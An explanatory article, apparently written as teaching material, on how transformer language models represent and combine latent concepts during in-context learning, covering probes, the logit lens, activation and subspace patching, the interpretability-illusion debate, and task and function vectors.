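# How transformer language models separate and combine latent concepts during in-context learning

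## What are latent concepts in in-context learning?

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Given "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," a capable model continues with "Ottawa", although the text contains no instruction to name capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model solves a task from examples in its prompt (the text it receives) without changing its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). Each worked example is a demonstration, and the case left to answer is the query. The number of shots is the number of demonstrations, so this is a two-shot prompt with Oshawa as its query.

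The prompt comes from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025). It omits both the rule that connects the first city of each pair to the second and Canada, the country that links Oshawa to Ottawa. Both are latent concepts, variables that help determine the answer but don't appear in the prompt. The rule is a task-level concept because all the demonstrations share it, while the country is an item-level concept because it is specific to each input (Australia for Sydney, France for Nantes, Canada for Oshawa). An unstated middle item like Canada is also called a bridge entity.

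A latent concept can be a number. In "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the answer is 6, since each second number is the first plus 4. The offset 4 is a task-level concept, and there is no bridge entity between 2 and 6. Unlike countries, offsets have a natural order, with 5 close to 4 and far from 40, so we can ask whether a model's internal states for different offsets keep that order.

Two demonstrations can fit more than one rule. Pairing Sydney with Canberra and Nantes with Paris fits both "the country's capital" and "a city in the same country that lies farther from the equator", and both rules allow Ottawa as the answer for Oshawa. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which rule the model has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, treat the concept as a hidden function c that generates every answer, y = c(x), and distinguish the ability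 to answer a new query from the ability to state c. They gave four models 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to rule out all but one of the concepts they allowed. The models often answered new queries well but described the concept wrongly. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the concept, but a wrong description doesn't prove that it hasn't, since a model might use a rule that it cannot put into words. Some theorists describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs possible concepts by how well they fit the demonstrations.

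### How a transformer arrives at "Ottawa"

The models in question are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers known as the token's embedding. From then on each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the stream is a sum:

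residual stream = token embedding + outputs of the attention heads so far + outputs of the MLPs so far

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last comma of the prompt can read part of the stream at "Oshawa" and add it to the comma's stream. The MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the effects of "Oshawa" and the demonstrations in the stream at the last comma and raise the logit of "Ottawa".

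Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers of 32 heads each (1,472 heads in total), a residual stream of 4,608 numbers per position, and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. A representation of "Canada" would need only a small subspace of that stream, meaning a set of directions in the space of possible vectors. A single head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to different subspaces without interfering with one another. What they write stays there until a later layer removes it.

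This arrangement allows a model to handle task-level and item-level concepts at different depths, as it does in translation. All the demonstrations in a translation prompt share an output language, while the meaning of the word to translate is specific to the query. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues copied internal states from a run on one translation prompt into a run on another, and found that the model encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the word's meaning.

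### What "disentangled" can mean

The word has several senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

In the weakest sense, representations cluster by concept whatever else varies. In a second prompt, "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," the demonstrations pair each city with its country's telephone calling code. The right answer is now 1 instead of Ottawa, but the country is still Canada. If an attention head writes nearly the same vector for both prompts, and a quite different one when the query is an Italian city, its output clusters by country. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* uses the word this way. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Clustering is only a correlation. A vector that encoded the country's main language would separate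 Italy from Spain just as well, and later layers might ignore the vector in either case.

A more geometric sense places concepts in orthogonal subspaces, meaning that every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. A shift along the country directions then leaves the coordinates for "capital or calling code" unchanged. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives a related formal definition that requires the subspaces to be independent but not necessarily perpendicular. Its example is a small grid on which an object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into subspaces that each respond to only one of these changes. The colour subspace may have several dimensions, and its axes may point in any direction.

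This definition of disentanglement depends on how one chooses to divide up the changes, and some divisions are impossible. The standard example is rotation in three dimensions. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order, so no representation can separate rotations by axis. For language models, the definition implies only that the claim "the model disentangles the country" is incomplete until one specifies what the model disentangles the country from.

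The most demanding sense requires that someone can change one concept inside the model without changing the others. This test changes the representation and looks at the effect on the output, whereas Higgins and colleagues consider how the representation responds to changes in the world. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared this test with the weaker senses, using sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a model's internal vector as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features responded to a single concept. The researchers then forced the feature most correlated with each concept to a high value and recorded what else changed.

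Pushing a feature also changed many concepts other than the intended one. The researchers' selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others, and it averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder and two fairly small models. The score is harsh because it adds up side effects on several concepts, so the intended change could still be the largest single effect. Even so, the features did not control individual concepts as cleanly as the correlations had suggested. When the researchers pushed two features at the same time, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so interference between features does not explain the failure.

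Features can have additive effects without being independent. In a hypothetical example, one feature raises the score for "science" by 3 and the score for "past tense" by 2, while another raises "past tense" by 4. Together they raise "past tense" by 6, the sum of their separate effects, but using the first feature to change a sentence's topic also changes its tense.

### What "composition" can mean

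Composition usually means applying one function after another. If f is "the country of" and g is "the capital of", then f(Oshawa) = Canada, g(Canada) = Ottawa, and the whole task is y = g(f(x)). In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built a collection of such tasks and prompted models with ten demonstrations of each. One task takes a word's antonym and translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". The order of the functions can matter. Dropping the last letter of "responsible" and then reversing the rest gives "lbisnopser", but reversing first and then dropping the last letter gives "elbisnopse". A model that composes in this sense has to produce the intermediate value f(x) before the answer.

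Several factors can also apply at once, in no particular order, like the position and colour of the object on the grid. The concepts that Liu and colleagues test are also of this kind. An item has attributes that can each be low, medium or high, and it belongs to the concept if it meets all of a set of conditions, at least one of them, or at least m out of K. The Oshawa prompt contains both forms of composition. Oshawa, Canada and Ottawa form a chain, but the step from Canada to Ottawa also needs a second factor, "capital" as opposed to "calling code", which comes from the demonstrations.

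Suppose we took a vector for Canada from one place and a vector for "capital" from another, and adding them made the model favour Ottawa. That would be a striking result, but the mere presence of a sum is not, since every component of a transformer writes to the residual stream by adding. Vector addition also need not involve an intermediate step, such as identifying the country. If adding one fixed vector to the embedding of any city lands near its country's capital, the model can get from Oshawa to Ottawa in a single shift. Khandelwal and Pavlick call such a task a translation, in the geometric sense. The shift cannot take Sydney and Perth to exactly the same point, because they start from different places, but it only has to get close enough for Canberra to receive the highest score.

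### The direct route

That single shift is one form of the rival explanation, that the model may map cities to capitals without ever representing a country. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this direct computation, where the model goes from the city x to the capital g(f(x)) with no readily detectable representation of the country f(x). The model may still represent Canada even if the method used to look for it doesn't find it.

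A direct route could also be a simple lookup. Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head in a one-layer model without MLPs acts like a table of three-token patterns. Each pattern consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more or less likely. "Oshawa", a comma and "Ottawa" could be one such pattern. Larger models could store the same association in more complex ways, and for well-known cities the training text must contain many sentences that mention the city and capital together.

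The two explanations differ in how much a model has to store. Suppose it must handle 400 cities in 40 countries and give either the country's capital or its calling code. Direct lookup takes 800 associations. Going through the country takes 400 links from city to country and 80 from country to answer, 480 in all, and each further kind of answer adds 40 links instead of 400. This saving is a reason to expect composition, though a large model can store many redundant associations. The study behind the Oshawa prompt found evidence that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model does use the country to produce its answer.

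Unfamiliar combinations should show whether a model composes facts or relies on stored pairs. A model that composes should answer for a village whose name has never appeared near that of the capital, provided it can recall the village's country and the country's capital, while a model that relies on stored pairs should fail. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this by training models on invented facts. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say immediately who created Kevin's favourite language, which stored pairs cannot explain. But when both facts were invented and the model had learned them separately, accuracy fell to chance, even though the model could recall each fact by itself.

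Small models trained from scratch seem to fit the lookup account better. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people and included only some of them in training text that joined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. With the best training mixture, a model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group who had been left out of the later question-answering practice. It correctly answered only 1% of two-step questions about people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, although it got 82% of the one-step questions about them right.

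Much larger models do better on combinations that hardly anyone would have written down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions like "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" and requires an immediate answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given filler text after each question to allow extra computation, answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for the older GPT-4. These questions spell out both steps, whereas in the Oshawa prompt the model must also infer the steps from the demonstrations.

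Even a clean result on unfamiliar combinations would not quite decide between the explanations. A model that maps cities directly to capitals by a fixed shift, rather than a table of pairs, can give the right answer for cities it has never seen next to their capitals. Composition can also fail when the model has both facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that a transformer runs through its layers once and in order, so if the link from Canada to Ottawa is only in early layers and the link from Oshawa to Canada is only in later ones, the model retrieves "Canada" after it has passed the layers that could use it.

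## How can a researcher tell whether a model represents and uses a concept?

Correct answers don't show whether a model uses Canada as an intermediate step, so researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some methods only read these numbers, while others change them and record how the output changes. Changing them gives better evidence that the model uses a concept, but it can also produce the expected answer through a computation that the model never performs otherwise.

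### Reading activations

The simplest method takes activations from many prompts and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* uses ten prompts for each of twelve combinations of country (Italy or Spain), input type (city, university or landmark) and output type (capital or calling code). The researchers recorded the output of a pair of attention heads at the last token of each of the 120 prompts to see whether these outputs cluster by country regardless of input and output type.

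Cosine similarity can mislead when all the vectors share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second coordinates separate them perfectly. High similarity may also reflect something simpler than the concept. To check this for some other heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the prompts still showed that the answer should be a capital or a calling code but left no rule to infer. The heads' vectors stayed close to those from the real puzzles, which links these heads to the kind of answer rather than to the solution.

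Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. It also gives each direction's share of the total variance. For the number puzzles, the same researchers trained a small two-layer transformer, averaged one layer's attention output over 200 prompts for each offset, and used PCA to see whether the averages lie in order along a line. This test needs many offsets, because any two points lie on a line. Averaging also removes the scatter among prompts with the same offset, and later layers may never use a direction that has a lot of variance.

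A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept, such as the query's country, from a model's activations. They measure its accuracy on activations left out of the training, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. Probes at successive points in a network show where a concept becomes easy to predict. The researchers placed them at four points in their small model and presented the results as causal evidence. But a probe doesn't change the model, so it can show only that the information is present. A model that has read "Oshawa" may well hold information about Canada's languages and climate, even if the task doesn't need it.

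The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary. It requires no training. Khandelwal and Pavlick used it to look for intermediate values, such as the antonym in their antonym-to-Spanish task. At each layer, they recorded the best reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.1 for tenth) that the intermediate value reached at any token of the query. The lens can rank only single tokens, so they represented each word by its first token and dropped cases like "modern" and "moderno", where both words start with the same token.

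A high rank for "Canada" in the middle layers shows that the stream points towards that word, but later layers may not use it. A low rank doesn't show that the country is absent, since the model could represent it in directions that the final matrix doesn't translate into "Canada". As a cross-check, Khandelwal and Pavlick used a Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a separate prompt made up of pairs of identical tokens, so that the model repeats whatever the vector stands for. The two methods gave broadly similar results, but both turn activations into words, so both could miss a concept that the model represents in some other form.

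### Steering and activation patching

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. For example, a researcher might add the average activation for Canadian cities minus the average for Italian ones, then measure how far the output moves towards Canadian answers. Steering can also test intermediate values. If a model represents offsets along a line, a vector halfway between those for "add 1" and "add 7" should make the model add 4.

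A successful intervention shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model already represented a concept there, because a vector that directly promoted the word "Ottawa" would also produce "Ottawa". The researcher also chooses the vector's strength, and a strong vector can move the residual stream into states that no real prompt produces.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from an actual run on another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Florence," whose answer is Rome, and on the same prompt with "Oshawa" in place of "Florence", whose answer is Ottawa. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head at the last comma, with its value from the Oshawa run. The later layers compute as usual. If Ottawa becomes more likely relative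 to Rome, the component carries something that matters for the choice between them.

Overwriting a component with noise or an average value would also show whether the task depends on it. But that method picks up every component that is necessary for the task, including those that handle low-level processing. Using two prompts that differ only in the query's country narrows the search to components that respond to that difference.

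The logit difference is the logit of the normal answer minus that of the alternative answer. The usual measure of a patch is the change in this difference as a share of its original size:

patching effect = (normal logit difference − patched logit difference) / normal logit difference

Suppose the normal answer, Rome, has a logit of 14 and the alternative, Ottawa, has a logit of 8. The difference is 6, and the patch changes it to −1.5, so the effect is (6 − (−1.5)) / 6 = 1.25. An effect of 0 means the difference did not change, 1 means the two answers have equal logits, and anything above 1 means the alternative has the higher logit. A negative effect means the patch increased the normal answer's lead.

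The same 1.25 can come from two different results. Ottawa might rise from 8 to 15.5 while Rome stays at 14, which probably makes Ottawa the model's answer. Or Rome might fall from 14 to 6.5 while Ottawa stays at 8, in which case the patch has only lowered the old answer's score, and hundreds of other words may still score higher than Ottawa. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* therefore also reports the rank of the new answer before and after the patch. A jump from 800th place to the top ten is hard to explain by a drop in Rome's score alone.

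A patch with no effect doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant, since other components sometimes take over when one fails. The researchers also often got better results when they multiplied the copied vector by about 2. The model never produced the doubled vector, so patching with it is partly steering.

### Cross-type patching

The Oshawa patch leaves an ambiguity. The copied activation might represent Canada, which later layers turn into Ottawa, or it might already represent Ottawa. The same researchers separated these possibilities with two prompts of different types:

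1. The normal prompt pairs cities with capitals: "Shanghai, Beijing. Busan, Seoul. Birmingham," with London as the answer.
2. The alternative prompt pairs universities with calling codes: "Nagoya University, 81. EPFL," with 41 as the answer, because EPFL is in Switzerland.
3. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations.
4. The researcher runs the normal prompt again, with one component's activation at the last token replaced by its value from the EPFL run.
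5. The patching effect and the rank are then calculated for Bern, the capital of the alternative prompt's country, against London.

Bern is not the right answer to either prompt. If the patch had copied a finished answer, the model should favour 41. The model can favour Bern only by combining Switzerland from the EPFL run with "capital" from the demonstrations in the normal prompt. Patching two attention heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model often has this effect. The simplest explanation is that the heads pass on a country, though a set of Swiss facts that included Bern would produce the same result.

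Scoring more candidate answers can show more precisely what a copied state carries. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied a state from a run that gives the German antonym of one word into a run that gives the Spanish antonym of another, then scored both words' antonyms in both languages. The first word's Spanish antonym scored higher after the copy, which copying the German answer alone can't explain. Its German antonym also scored higher, so the state also carried either that answer or the German task. When they copied states between two arithmetic tasks, doubling x + 10 and doubling x + 100, the score rose most for the answer from the source run. The copied state therefore seems more likely to have carried an answer than an intermediate value.

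### Patching a subspace

A patch that replaces a component's whole activation can't show whether the concepts inside it are separate. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along chosen directions:

patched state = corrupted state + P(clean state − corrupted state)

The projection P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. If the clean state is (5, 2), the corrupted state is (1, 4), and the subspace is the first axis, then the clean state minus the corrupted state is (4, −2). P reduces this difference to (4, 0), and adding that to the corrupted state gives the patched state, (5, 4).

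*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The clean prompt has twelve consistent demonstrations. The corrupted prompt has the same format and query, but its demonstrations no longer follow one rule, for example because the answers are in the wrong order. The recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that a patch restores. If accuracy is 80% with the clean prompt, 40% with the corrupted one and 70% after the patch, the recovery rate is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 75%.

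Three controls tested whether the effect was specific to the chosen subspace. The first patched the complement, meaning every direction outside the subspace. If this also restored task performance, the subspace would have no special role. The second patched a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, to check whether changing that many dimensions was enough to produce the effect. The third patched a subspace estimated from an unrelated task, to check whether directions that matter for some other task would also produce it. Patching the chosen subspace had a large effect, and the controls had almost none.

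However, these controls don't show that the subspace carries the task. Tang and colleagues found it at layer 30 of a 32-layer model by looking for directions in which the model's states vary together with the output vectors of the correct answers, so it may carry the answer itself. The clean and corrupted prompts have the same query, so copying the answer would restore accuracy as well as copying the rule would, and all three controls would still fail. A better test would take the clean state from a prompt with a different query. The model should then answer its own query correctly if the subspace carries the rule, but give the other query's answer if the subspace carries an answer.

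### The interpretability illusion

Subspace patching can also succeed through directions that play no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output normally comes from the third number. The first is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't.

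Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, where the state is (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first and second axes also gives an output of 5. The first numbers of the two states differ by 4, and this patch adds half of that difference to each of the first two numbers, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second patch gets the same output as the correct one by using variation in the disconnected first number to activate the dormant second number.

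Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave the milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts with the two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch makes the model answer "John". They used distributed alignment search to choose the direction to patch. This method trains the direction until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

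They did this in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The table gives the patching effect as a percentage.

| What the patch replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

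Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet replacing it along a single direction closed almost half the gap between the names. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 directions don't affect its output. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect the same illusion in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

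The residual stream is less vulnerable because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position. The learned direction there kept nearly all its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name-copying heads can't read. They recommend patching at such bottlenecks and also checking a direction's role by other means.

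### Replies to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will tend to have a disconnected part.

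Their example is the third hidden number in the copying network, which both groups accept as the real carrier of the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The output ignores the part (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test too. But the definition of a one-direction patch requires a direction of length 1, and their calculation doesn't rescale the remainder. After rescaling, the output reaches 5. The illusory direction has the same rescaled remainder, so it also passes. In this small network, the test therefore gives both directions the same result under either calculation. It gives different results for the two places in GPT-2, where the output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

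Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of the patching effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, the measured effect is about 50%, although the model still prefers the same name. In GPT-2, patching the MLP direction changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues take the low figure as a failure to find anything in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of this size matters, because several components often contribute to one signal and three such shifts together would change the answer. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how large an effect needs an explanation, but they agree that the information about name order is in the residual stream after layer 8.

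Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest against another experiment, where Makelov and colleagues made a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to "return the answer" from the other prompt to succeed, and that researchers should test directions on examples they didn't train on. The GPT-2 name experiment is less open to this objection because it used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

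Another defence is to choose subspaces without considering the effect of patching them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that does this by dividing activations into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible. The illusory direction depends heavily on directions outside it, so this method should not select it.

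### Can change the answer, or normally produces it

A successful patch shows that a component can change an answer, but not that the model normally relies on that component. For example, researchers can change a fact that a model states by making a small edit to one MLP layer's weights, and the edit often works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that many such edits are nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction, which can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

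*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention create unusual internal states. Some of these states are harmless, while others activate hidden pathways that lead to the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off revealed which patches had depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", distributed alignment search tended to find these pathways. When the researchers trained it on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successful patches worked mainly through the planted route. The distance between a patched state and the nearest natural one did not help identify these patches.

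The same researchers looked for natural examples in unmodified models. They restricted later MLP units to the range of values seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the most obvious directions from the search. Their method is less reliable when every unit stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out hidden pathways of that kind.

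A simpler warning sign is a direction that has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole state. If one direction's effect exceeds the total, the rest of the state must have an opposite effect. In the table above, GPT-2's whole MLP activation has an effect of −8 percentage points and the direction alone has an effect of 46.7, so the rest of the activation contributes about −55. Even the residual-stream direction exceeds the whole state's effect by 17 points. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to training that keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained directions to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole state.

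To show that a model normally uses a direction, a researcher has to connect it to the components that write to it and those that read from it. Makelov and colleagues showed that the attention heads known to signal name order write to the direction they learned in GPT-2's residual stream. They also calculated which direction most affects the attention of the name-copying heads. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned one, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

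## How do demonstrations become a representation of the task?

Two research groups found that a single vector can replace the demonstrations in a prompt. They took the vector from a model that had just read examples of a task and inserted it while the model processed a prompt without examples. The model often performed the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the state of the residual stream at one token and calls it a task vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds up the outputs of a few attention heads and calls the result a function vector. Both vectors represent a task-level concept, such as "name the capital".

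### Extracting and injecting the vector

Hendel and colleagues used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where the task is to name a colour. They saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →", replacing the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the saved state. Plum, the dummy query, isn't yellow, so the saved state can't produce "Yellow" for corn just by carrying a finished answer. The subspace experiment of Tang and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

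Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations, compared with 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector. Hendel and colleagues also injected a vector into prompts that demonstrated a different task. When the demonstrations showed past tenses and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers seem to rely mainly on the vector, even though they still had access to the demonstrations.

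A function vector takes more work to extract:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show a rule.
3. During these runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
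5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for the task of interest. The sum is the function vector.
6. To inject it, add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Todd and colleagues built function vectors from ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. Adding the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in prompts without demonstrations. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences: after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7%.

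The same vector leads to a different answer for each query, so it can't contain the answer. It also loses most of its effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers before them use it to compute the answer. But some of its information is about the kind of answer to give. When Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to a country-to-capital vector, the top ten tokens included "capital", "Paris" and "Madrid". Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

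### Queries, keys and values

Neither study explained how a model builds the vector from separate examples. That depends on how attention heads choose what to read. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector is not the same thing as the prompt's query.) When a head gathers information for the last token, it compares that token's query vector, q, with the key, k, of each position it can read. The comparison gives each position a score, s, and the scores determine the attention weights:

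s = (q · k) / √d, where d is the length of the key

attention weight of a position = exp(s) / sum of exp(s) over all positions

head's output = sum of (attention weight × value) over all positions

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A final matrix converts the weighted sum of values into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what it copies.

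### Examples inform one another first

The simplest way to build a task vector would be to process each example separately and let the heads at the last token combine the results. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether this is enough. They studied the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on five tasks, such as capitalising a word, giving a verb's past tense and naming a country's capital. To cut the connection from an earlier position to a later one, they replaced the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one with keys and values from a prompt of random words. Other positions could still read the originals.

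The researchers first kept only the connections from each example's input to its own output, from each output to the last token, and from the query to the last token. The model retained at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and on naming capital cities. They then restored some connections between examples, from inputs to later inputs and from outputs to later outputs. With the best selection for each task, the model recovered at least 90% of its normal accuracy on ten-shot prompts. The same selections worked in the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

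The researchers call the exchange of information between examples contextualization and the final gathering aggregation. Contextualization happens mostly in the lower half of the network, and aggregation mostly in the middle and upper layers. The heads whose outputs make up the function vector belong mainly to the aggregation stage.

In further patching experiments, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information that the last token receives from the examples. Performance held up when the replacement came from other valid examples of the same task, but collapsed when it came from examples that paired inputs with arbitrary outputs. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation between inputs and outputs without the particular words that demonstrated it. This is good evidence that the model separates a task-level concept from the items in the demonstrations.

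### The vector as a weighted sum

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured how much each example contributes. They calculated a function vector for each prompt separately instead of averaging over many prompts. To isolate one example, they blocked the last token from reading anything except that example and the query, and then added up the outputs of the same heads. A five-shot prompt gives five such contributions, v₁ to v₅. They then looked for weights that rebuild the vector of the full prompt:

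full vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + w₅v₅

In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the rebuilt vectors closely matched the originals, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and a mean R² (the share of the variation that the sum reproduces) of at least 0.875. In three-shot and five-shot prompts, injecting the rebuilt vector recovered most of the original vector's effect on accuracy. A smaller check on 20-shot prompts gave a looser fit, with cosine similarities from 0.85 to 0.97, and the rebuilt vectors reached 82% to 112% of the originals' accuracy.

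Attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so removing the other examples could change how the head processes the remaining one. The result therefore doesn't follow simply from the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum. The researchers also had to use the same five weights for every prompt in a batch instead of adjusting them to each prompt. When they rebuilt each vector from the contributions of a different prompt for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85. Much of the fit therefore comes from what all examples of a task have in common, and a smaller part from the particular examples in the prompt.

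An isolated example is also not fully independent, because it normally already contains information from earlier examples when the last token attends to it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with all attention between examples blocked. The sum still fitted well, but the weights were different.

### More weight on the clearest examples

The weights change most when some examples are ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let, let" could mean "give the past tense" or "copy the word", while "make, made" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues placed unambiguous examples second and fourth in five-shot prompts and obtained these weights:

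| Attention between examples | 1: ambiguous | 2: clear | 3: ambiguous | 4: clear | 5: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Normal | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

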